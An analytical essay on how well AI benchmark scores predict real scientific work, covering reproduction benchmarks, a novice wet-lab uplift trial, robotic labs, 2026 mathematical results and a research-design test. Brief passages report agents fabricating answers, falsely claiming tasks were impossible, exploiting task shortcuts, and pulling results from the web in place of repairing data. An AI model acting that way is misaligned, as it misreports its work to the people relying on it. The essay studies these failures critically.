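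Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by 45.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science but only 1.2 on BixBench3. The mathematics tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science can't explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra also gained 42 points on the life-science tasks. One likely reason is that the reviewers had selected tasks that were hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lowered its starting score. The harness could matter too, since the models used Codex on Terminal-Bench-Science and a simple ReAct loop on BixBench3. The highest achievable score on BixBench3 may also be well below 1, because some source papers could describe their methods too vaguely for anyone to reproduce the files. Until someone separates these causes, neither benchmark alone is a good guide to how fast agents are improving at long analyses.

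### Two tests of reproducing published work

CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench both test whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Bisht and colleagues report that models perform contradictorily on the two, and conclude that at least one of the benchmarks doesn't properly measure the intended ability. They attribute the finding to *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, a position paper by Thais, Trotta and colleagues that lists conflicting claims about basic capabilities among the problems of AI in science.

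The tests differ in what they give the agent. *CORE-Bench* (2024) provides the original code. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), built from 20 astrophysics papers, provides the data and the paper with its results hidden, and the agent must write the code itself. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in social science between rerunning the original code and rebuilding an analysis from the methods and data alone.

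| | CORE-Bench Hard | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Computer science, medicine, social science | Astrophysics |
| Authors' code | Supplied | Withheld |
| Size | 45 papers | 111 tasks from 20 papers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 18% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 16% |

Kapoor and colleagues obtained the CORE-Bench scores by running these models in a harness called CORE-Agent. All four models did better when they had the code, and their order was the same on both tests apart from a tie. These early results don't contradict each other, because the tests can be valid measures of different skills, and a model can be good at running code but bad at writing it from a description.

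Scores on the tests diverged later, as CORE-Bench scores rose. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked through agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. They corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. On the revised test, GPT-5 in the Codex harness scored 84.6%, whereas it had scored 26.7% before at the same reasoning setting. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, scored 100%.

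Much of the improvement seems to come from the harness. On the same revised tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Someone who tested models only in CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 never failed, would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was much worse at reproducing papers.

The highest score on ReplicationBench was 22%, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved in October 2025 with a simple harness. Comparing this score with recent CORE-Bench scores doesn't separate the effects of newer models, better harnesses and easier tasks. A fair comparison would run the same current agents on both tests.

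Agents in both studies misjudged when to stop. ReplicationBench allowed six hours, but the median run lasted 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two minutes for o4-mini. Agents often quit after wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. In early runs they also made up answers. Ye and colleagues say they prevented this by improving the prompts and hiding the results more thoroughly. On the revised CORE-Bench, agents more often kept going too long than gave up too early. Of 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, the agent used up its time on repeated failed repairs in 14 and gave up in seven.

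The CORE-Bench logs also provide some evidence about self-correction. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 68% when they abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own. Harder problems probably lead to more rewriting, but the gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where different runs had tried both approaches. In one task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that links to its data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

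An agent that can identify a paper may not need to run its code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that CORE-Bench scores were inflated because agents could see papers' titles and authors. On the study's own anonymised benchmark, Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of results and Codex 62.1%. On the revised CORE-Bench, however, Codex did at least as well as Claude Code. This conflict is more serious than the one between CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench because both tests supply the code, though the model versions may have differed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also points out a selection bias in CORE-Bench, which draws on a site where authors post code that already runs. A score near 100% on such papers is weak evidence that an agent would succeed with an ordinary paper's code.

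To see whether agents help with less carefully chosen papers, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. Five solo sessions reached the three-hour limit, and no session with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work except the setup. The experiment measured speed and didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct, but it's more direct evidence of usefulness than another accuracy score would be.

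### What a published answer can't test

In nearly all these benchmarks, someone has already chosen the question, and often the method too. Koch and colleagues had to specify methods because an agent that used a different valid method could produce a different table and fail. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* similarly criticizes social science benchmarks for mostly testing whether an existing analysis can be rerun, rather than the choices that turn a question into an analysis.

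Using a published result as the answer also assumes that it's right. If the original researchers made a mistake, an agent that avoids it loses points. GeneBench-Pro gets around this by using simulated data, whose creators know the true answer. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) instead has agents find new data and retest claims from 39 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Some of the claims are known not to hold up, according to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, so an agent can't do well by confirming everything.

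Small numbers of tasks make the rankings uncertain. If a model's scores on the 20 BixBench3 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, its average has a standard error of 0.067. The averages of the top ten models are all within 0.063 of each other. Comparisons between models can be more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks, but models with similar averages often did well on different tasks.

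Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks. On average, a BixBench3 run cost $43 and took 6.8 hours, and the most expensive run cost $525. Testing 13 models once on each of the 20 tasks therefore cost about $11,000, and 80 tasks would have cost about $45,000. Running each model only once per task also doesn't measure how reliable it is. Cheaper models may make larger tests affordable. GPT-6 Luna scores 0.369 on BixBench3 at an average of $1.18 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.248 at $129.14.

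## Benchmark scores and work in the physical laboratory

Every analysis in BixBench3 starts from data that someone else has collected. Collecting new data means working at a bench, where cells die, samples get mixed up and inexperienced researchers measure out the wrong volume. The best models have beaten specialists on written tests about this kind of work since 2025. A few studies have examined whether this advantage carries over to the laboratory.

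### Scores on tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and some of its questions include images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first results, from April 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on topics within their own specialities.

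A month later, Lennart Justen compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison as evidence that leading models outperform experts on questions about protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge.

VCT scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model did equally well on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its original score. The figures exclude questions the model refused to answer. The model's scores fell, however, on two other tests, one on molecular biology and one on highly specialised biological knowledge.

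The all-or-nothing marking makes the experts look worse than they are. If a question has six statements and someone has an independent 77% chance of judging each one correctly, they will get the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). Someone who judges 92% of statements correctly will score about 61%. The model's lead is large either way, but experts who score 21.6% may know most of the relevant facts.

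### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help people with little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using language models, and the models ran without the safety filters that might have stopped them from answering.

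The trial had five tasks, which Active Site, the organisation that ran it, describes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as foundational skills for many procedures. Three tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment.

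Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid part of the cost and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The table shows the main result and the results for growing cells, the task where models seemed to help most. P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

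| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. This is the trial's best evidence of a benefit, but it isn't strong. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. A simple adjustment would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither cell-growing result would meet it.

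### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance strongly affected how they were split between the groups. If models made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the nine in the model group about 76% of the time. The result would have been significant only if at least eight of the nine had been in that group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

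Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far higher than the actual rates. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

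The trial therefore can't show that models were useless, but it is strong evidence against the forecasts. Four of the 77 people in the model group finished, so the 95% interval for the group's completion rate is roughly 2% to 13%, well below 27%.

Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group using AI models than in the other group. These aren't 21 separate successes, because the steps come in sequence, and a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. A statistical model that allowed for the sequence gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further.

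After seeing how few people had finished, the team added another analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence alone, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The method can reverse the direction of the effect because it uses results from tasks with many successes to inform the estimate for tasks with few. That is reasonable if models help to a similar degree with all the tasks, but the trial can't confirm that they do.

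### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit when novices worked only at a computer. They used eight sets of problems, including the VCT, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that preceded LABBench2. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had no models on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

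| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| What participants started with | A goal and a stocked laboratory | A problem written by specialists |
| What counted as success | A physical sample that met a measured standard, or accurate measurements | A correct answer or a working design on a computer |
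| Estimated benefit (95% interval) | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |

Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used much the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the two intervals don't quite overlap, although they measure different kinds of success and so aren't strictly comparable.

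The most important difference is probably what participants had to hand in. In the computer study, participants could submit the model's answer unchanged, and would often have scored higher by doing so, since models working alone frequently beat novices who used them. In the laboratory, someone has to carry out even a correct instruction by hand without killing the cells.

The computer study also left less for the model to work out, because a specialist had already decided what was relevant and described it in technical terms. A novice in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong and know what to ask. This difference can matter a great deal even when no novice is involved. On LabBench, which tests choosing the next experiment from real laboratory records, agents rarely chose well, but Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints revealed that the agents had the necessary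 knowledge. A VCT question resembles such a hint because it includes the relevant statements, and the model only has to identify which are true.

In the computer study, most of the written answers came from only ten people, and a few participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a fourfold difference. But the study mainly shows that people can use models to pass tests that the models can already pass.

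### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

A common explanation for the trial's result is that text can't convey tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching. Examples include how to keep a sample sterile or recognise unhealthy cells under a microscope. The participants' views fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

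The pattern of successes fits this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA went much worse, even though part of that task is reading sequences and planning on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the conversations and notebooks to see where the DNA task had failed. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of these 60 used a wrong combination of DNA in their last attempt, and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) made the correct products. The original analysis had instead measured the 12 successes against the 56 people it counted as having requested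 the right materials, which gave a success rate of 21% and seemed to point to a lack of practical skill. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong.

So poor advice probably held people back before their practical skills mattered. This makes the benchmark scores look worse as predictors, because the models fell short on a text problem, the kind on which they had scored highest. Better models could also help novices more than the trial suggests. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work.

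### Newer models and better users

The trial tested models that are now out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they had identified in the transcripts, and handle badly written prompts better. This is good evidence that the advice has improved. Higher VCT scores are much weaker evidence of better results in the laboratory, because the best model already outscored nearly all the experts two months before the trial began, and the novices still rarely finished. Repeating the trial with current models would be a far better test of whether laboratory results have improved than another written test.

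Another reply is that the novices used the models badly. About 40% of those who had models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a dish of cells could show details that a beginner might not think to describe. In the computer study, too, people often did worse than the models they were using. But participants in the trial who used models more didn't clearly do better at growing cells. The estimated effect of heavier use was positive, but the interval included both no benefit and a large one. Four hours of training may not have been enough, but the trial didn't compare different amounts.

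OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. Its 100 routine laboratory tasks test how agents interpret raw experimental data. The tasks come from real experiments and use images of gels and plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. Better prompting won't help much if a model misreads an image. OpenAI points out that benchmarks built from figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, which include failed experiments and conflicting observations. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports average scores of 66.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

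That is a large improvement between two models released in the same year, but some of the remaining errors are basic. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two different patterns in a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, its count of the colonies on a plate was about 12% too high. It made more mistakes than that figure suggests, because it both missed real colonies and counted empty spots, and these errors partly cancel out. According to DeepTech, OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

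BioBasicsBench is closer to laboratory work than the VCT is, though it doesn't require anyone to carry out the model's advice. It could show whether a model reads a plate correctly, but not whether a scientist who relied on that reading would get a better result.

### Models that direct robots

Connecting a model to an automated laboratory removes the inexperienced human from the test. A group led by universities in Sydney, Singapore, Lausanne and Berkeley took this approach in AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which it also released in November. The model proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, sensors measure the result, and the model decides what to try next. Seven models directed 4,079 real experiments at two sites. The organisers chose simple solution chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour, because it is cheap, quick and easy to repeat.

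DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for improving recipes in a simulation and 16.46 for doing so with real equipment. Noisy measurements and small errors by the machines probably contributed to the drop, along with any differences between the simulation and the real chemistry. Poor manual skill can't explain it. Most tasks also allowed only 12 rounds, which left little room to repeat a doubtful measurement. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met the strict standard.

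In some runs, the machines began to dispense slightly wrong volumes partway through, and the models weren't told. The models recovered in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude retested an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and concluded that the system had shifted. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Agents in Corral had made a similar mistake when they recognised contradictory evidence but kept their answer. Gemini, the best model at improving recipes with real equipment, did not recover in any of its three such runs. That may be bad luck, since a model with the average 60% recovery rate would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

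A much larger budget for experiments can produce a useful result even if most suggestions are poor. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in Scientific American, describes the project as running experiments at unprecedented speed. According to DeepTech, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins outside living cells over six rounds. It lowered the cost per unit of protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier baseline.

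This is a real laboratory gain, which no score on a written test could have established. It is less clear how much GPT-5 contributed, because the 40% figure is relative to an earlier baseline, not to what a conventional optimisation program might have found with the same robots and 36,000 tests.

### Help for scientists

Models may contribute more to research by helping experts than by helping novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can ask precise questions, recognise a bad suggestion and fit a good one into their work, all of which novices find difficult. If so, a trial with novices will underestimate the value of models to science, even if it accurately measures their value to novices.

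The evidence that AI models can help with laboratory work comes mostly from demonstrations. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning protocol and used the results to suggest further improvements, while scientists did the bench work. Such a demonstration shows that a model can contribute to a real experiment, but not how much the scientists would have achieved without it. There seem to be no randomised trials with experienced scientists at the bench, and even among novices, Hong and colleagues found only small or short hands-on studies before their own.

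Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* takes a cheaper approach. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, studied thousands of real experiments to find the changes scientists had made to get a published protocol working. Several experts reviewed these changes, which Benchling turned into tasks for models. Because the answers come from changes that worked in practice, they reflect laboratory work better than answers from a textbook would. But a different change might also have worked, and only running the experiment would show whether a model was wrong to suggest it.

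A model's predictions can also be compared with unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test based on 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have found the answers in a paper, and the skill would be useful to scientists deciding which experiments to pay for. With only 21 results, however, the score is imprecise. If a model called 14 correctly, it would score 67%, but the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing.

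## Benchmark scores and new discoveries

OpenAI's Bio-Probe compares a model's predictions with results that a few academics already have. A new discovery is a stricter test, because there is no published answer the model could have memorized. By the end of 2026, AI models had produced enough new results, especially in mathematics, for a rough independent check on exam scores.

### Exam scores before the mathematical results of 2026

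The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for high-school students. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of them, enough for a silver medal. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that it took two to three days instead of the 4.5 hours allowed. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reports that models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores a year later. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

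Epoch AI's FrontierMath is much harder. The 300 problems in its first three tiers can take expert mathematicians hours or days (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026). Tier 4 has another 50 problems, which can take weeks. Epoch AI tests models on the 48 it keeps private. GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13%, or six problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026 (Blockchain News, *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Mathematics on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

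The table puts these scores beside three of the year's main results.

| Date | Exam score | New result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad: silver-medal level | |
| July 2025 | Olympiad: gold-medal level | |
| October 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 13% | |
| January 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 31% | |
| By April 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 38% | |
| July 2026 | Olympiad: full marks | |
| 8 September 2026 | | Navier–Stokes solution |
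| 26 October 2026 | | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| 2 December 2026 | | Invariant subspace counterexample |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the question as one of the six remaining problems with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

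OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal Anthropic model built a counterexample.

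The rise in Tier 4 scores was good reason to expect new mathematics from AI models soon. The record went from six problems to 18 in about half a year, and the last of these scores came at least four months before the Navier–Stokes proof. Olympiad results were an earlier but vaguer sign. The 2025 systems had already solved five of the six problems, so olympiad scores had almost no room to rise during the 14 months before the proof.

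The importance of the new results would have been much harder to predict. A Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks, whereas the Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market on the record at the end of 2026, traders at one point gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. The median forecast was between 60% and 70%. Traders therefore expected much of the exam to remain unsolved at the end of a year in which AI settled a Millennium problem. Both are possible because one promising method may be enough to solve a famous problem, while some exam problems may need ideas the models lack.

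OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is another reason for caution. It funded the benchmark and has access to all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, along with most of the solutions. That access could have inflated its models' scores, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. In the first three tiers the difference went the other way, with 52% and 42%. Neither difference was statistically significant. There is no clear sign of leakage, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

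The olympiad scores did not predict which company would make the discoveries. Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce full marks in 2026, but the three results in the table came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Timing alone is also weak evidence of a link between scores and discoveries, because spending on computing power rose over the same period and would have predicted the discoveries just as well.

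### Unreleased models, large budgets and missing failures

The models that made these discoveries don't have published exam scores. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In posts reproduced by Code Newsletter, the company described the model as "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks" and said it was still being trained. Without a published score, outsiders can't tell whether the model that solved this Millennium problem would score 60% or 95% on Tier 4, and those scores would lead to very different predictions about the next model.

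OpenAI also used far more computing time than any exam does. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, for a total of up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. If a single attempt at a famous problem had a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of solving it. If a better model raised the chance per attempt to one in 10,000, the same number of attempts would have a 63% chance. Both models would almost certainly score 0% on an exam made of such problems. OpenAI's agents worked together, so this calculation doesn't describe their search, but it shows how an improvement too small for an exam to detect can make a large search much more likely to succeed.

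Progress by human mathematicians mattered too. Scientific American traces the key method, called forcing, to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. About a year before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up the method and used Anthropic's models to explore the possibilities. On 15 August they proved that solutions to the simpler Euler equations can blow up.

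Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about where the proof came from, though Scientific American reports that the proof follows a similar method. OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved.

Failures are harder to count than successes. Axios reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the remaining Millennium problems, and on 8 September the company announced a solution to one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports that the results were at different stages of checking, and that OpenAI warned that some of the informal ones might have problems. Even if all 722 are right, they don't give a success rate unless we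 also know how many problems the model tried. A model could produce 700 correct solutions after trying 1,000 problems or 100,000.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check, because a proof checker can verify them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, and that each month models are solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A link between exam scores and discoveries in mathematics might therefore not hold in chemistry or biology.

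PaperBenchX, the main subject of 黄's article, shows how much harder it can be to produce a sound result in other fields. Agents must repeat key computational experiments from published papers, using specialised scientific software. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten configurations, earned 59% of the points but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 experiments. For 70 of the experiments, no configuration fully reproduced the result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra spent nearly three hours simulating eight antennas for a phone. It had written a crucial dimension into a settings file, but the simulated structure didn't use it. The simulations converged and several measurements passed, so nothing in the software would have revealed the mistake.

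### An enzyme system with an unknown function

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that a proof checker could not verify. Its agents had found a set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a repeating stretch of DNA. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the result to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

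Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the search. About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours, a small fraction of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. The agents first collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems, then wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed the repeats "by eye" in the DNA beside a gene.

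Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It combines an enzyme identified in earlier studies, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Human scientists then tested it in the laboratory. When a virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats were copied into distinct short RNA molecules. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but as of mid-October nobody knew what it was. There was no evidence that ART edits genes, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

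The finding's novelty is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that the unpublished work describes the same patterns and is "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude.

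Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He thinks it's more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings, because Mestre's is unpublished.

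Outside biologists were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

ART is therefore hard to count as either a success or a failure for the models. Anyone with the sequence data can check that the repeats exist. But the files needed to establish whether Claude was first are unpublished, and nobody has finished the experiments needed to show whether the finding matters. If ART turns out to be useful, the agents' choice of candidates will look excellent. Judging their choices properly would also require following up the other reports and a sample of the thousands of candidates they rejected.

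### SnyderBench: good designs for less valuable questions

Anthropic's agents had to decide which patterns deserved attention, a judgement that exam questions don't require. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and Andy Myers tested a similar skill for Hall's research project, Free Systems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser and frequent co-author.

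They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work. Each model had 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Graders saw pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. The graders, some of them AI models and others doctoral candidates in American politics, judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

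The models' designs improved abruptly. GPT-4's proposals beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. Nearly all new models from January 2026 onward did better than Snyder's papers. These models looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event divides people or places almost at random. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons, according to DoNews' *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test.

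Most models did worse than Snyder at choosing questions. DoNews reports that only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat him, and that no OpenAI model won even half its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra designed excellent studies but did worse on questions than some weaker models. A high score for study design was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would choose a question worth studying.

Fable 5.1's win could be luck. If all 19 models were really equal to Snyder, and each had a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, at least one would do so about 38% of the time. The newer Fable 5.2 didn't repeat the result.

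The human graders didn't consistently agree about the quality of the questions, and Hall and Myers wonder whether it is a meaningful thing to measure at all. Disagreement would make the models look closer to Snyder than they are. Suppose graders apply a shared standard in a share *a* of comparisons and guess in the rest. If a model would win a share *w* under that standard, its observed win rate is

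*aw* + (1 − *a*)/2.

With *a* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.2, the model wins 44% of its comparisons instead of 20%. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so it can't explain why most models fell below 50%. A preference shared by the AI graders could explain it, even if political scientists wouldn't endorse that preference.

Using Snyder's work as the baseline makes both results harder to interpret. Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, when natural experiments were less common in political science, so a good doctoral student today might also improve on some of the designs. The published studies also had to use real data, whereas a proposal can rely on records that turn out not to exist. The comparison of research questions favours Snyder, because it sets the most cited papers of a long career against every usable proposal from each model. The test also covers only one scholar in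 one branch of political science, so it can't show whether models choose questions badly in other kinds of political research or in fields such as chemistry.

### What a fair test would need

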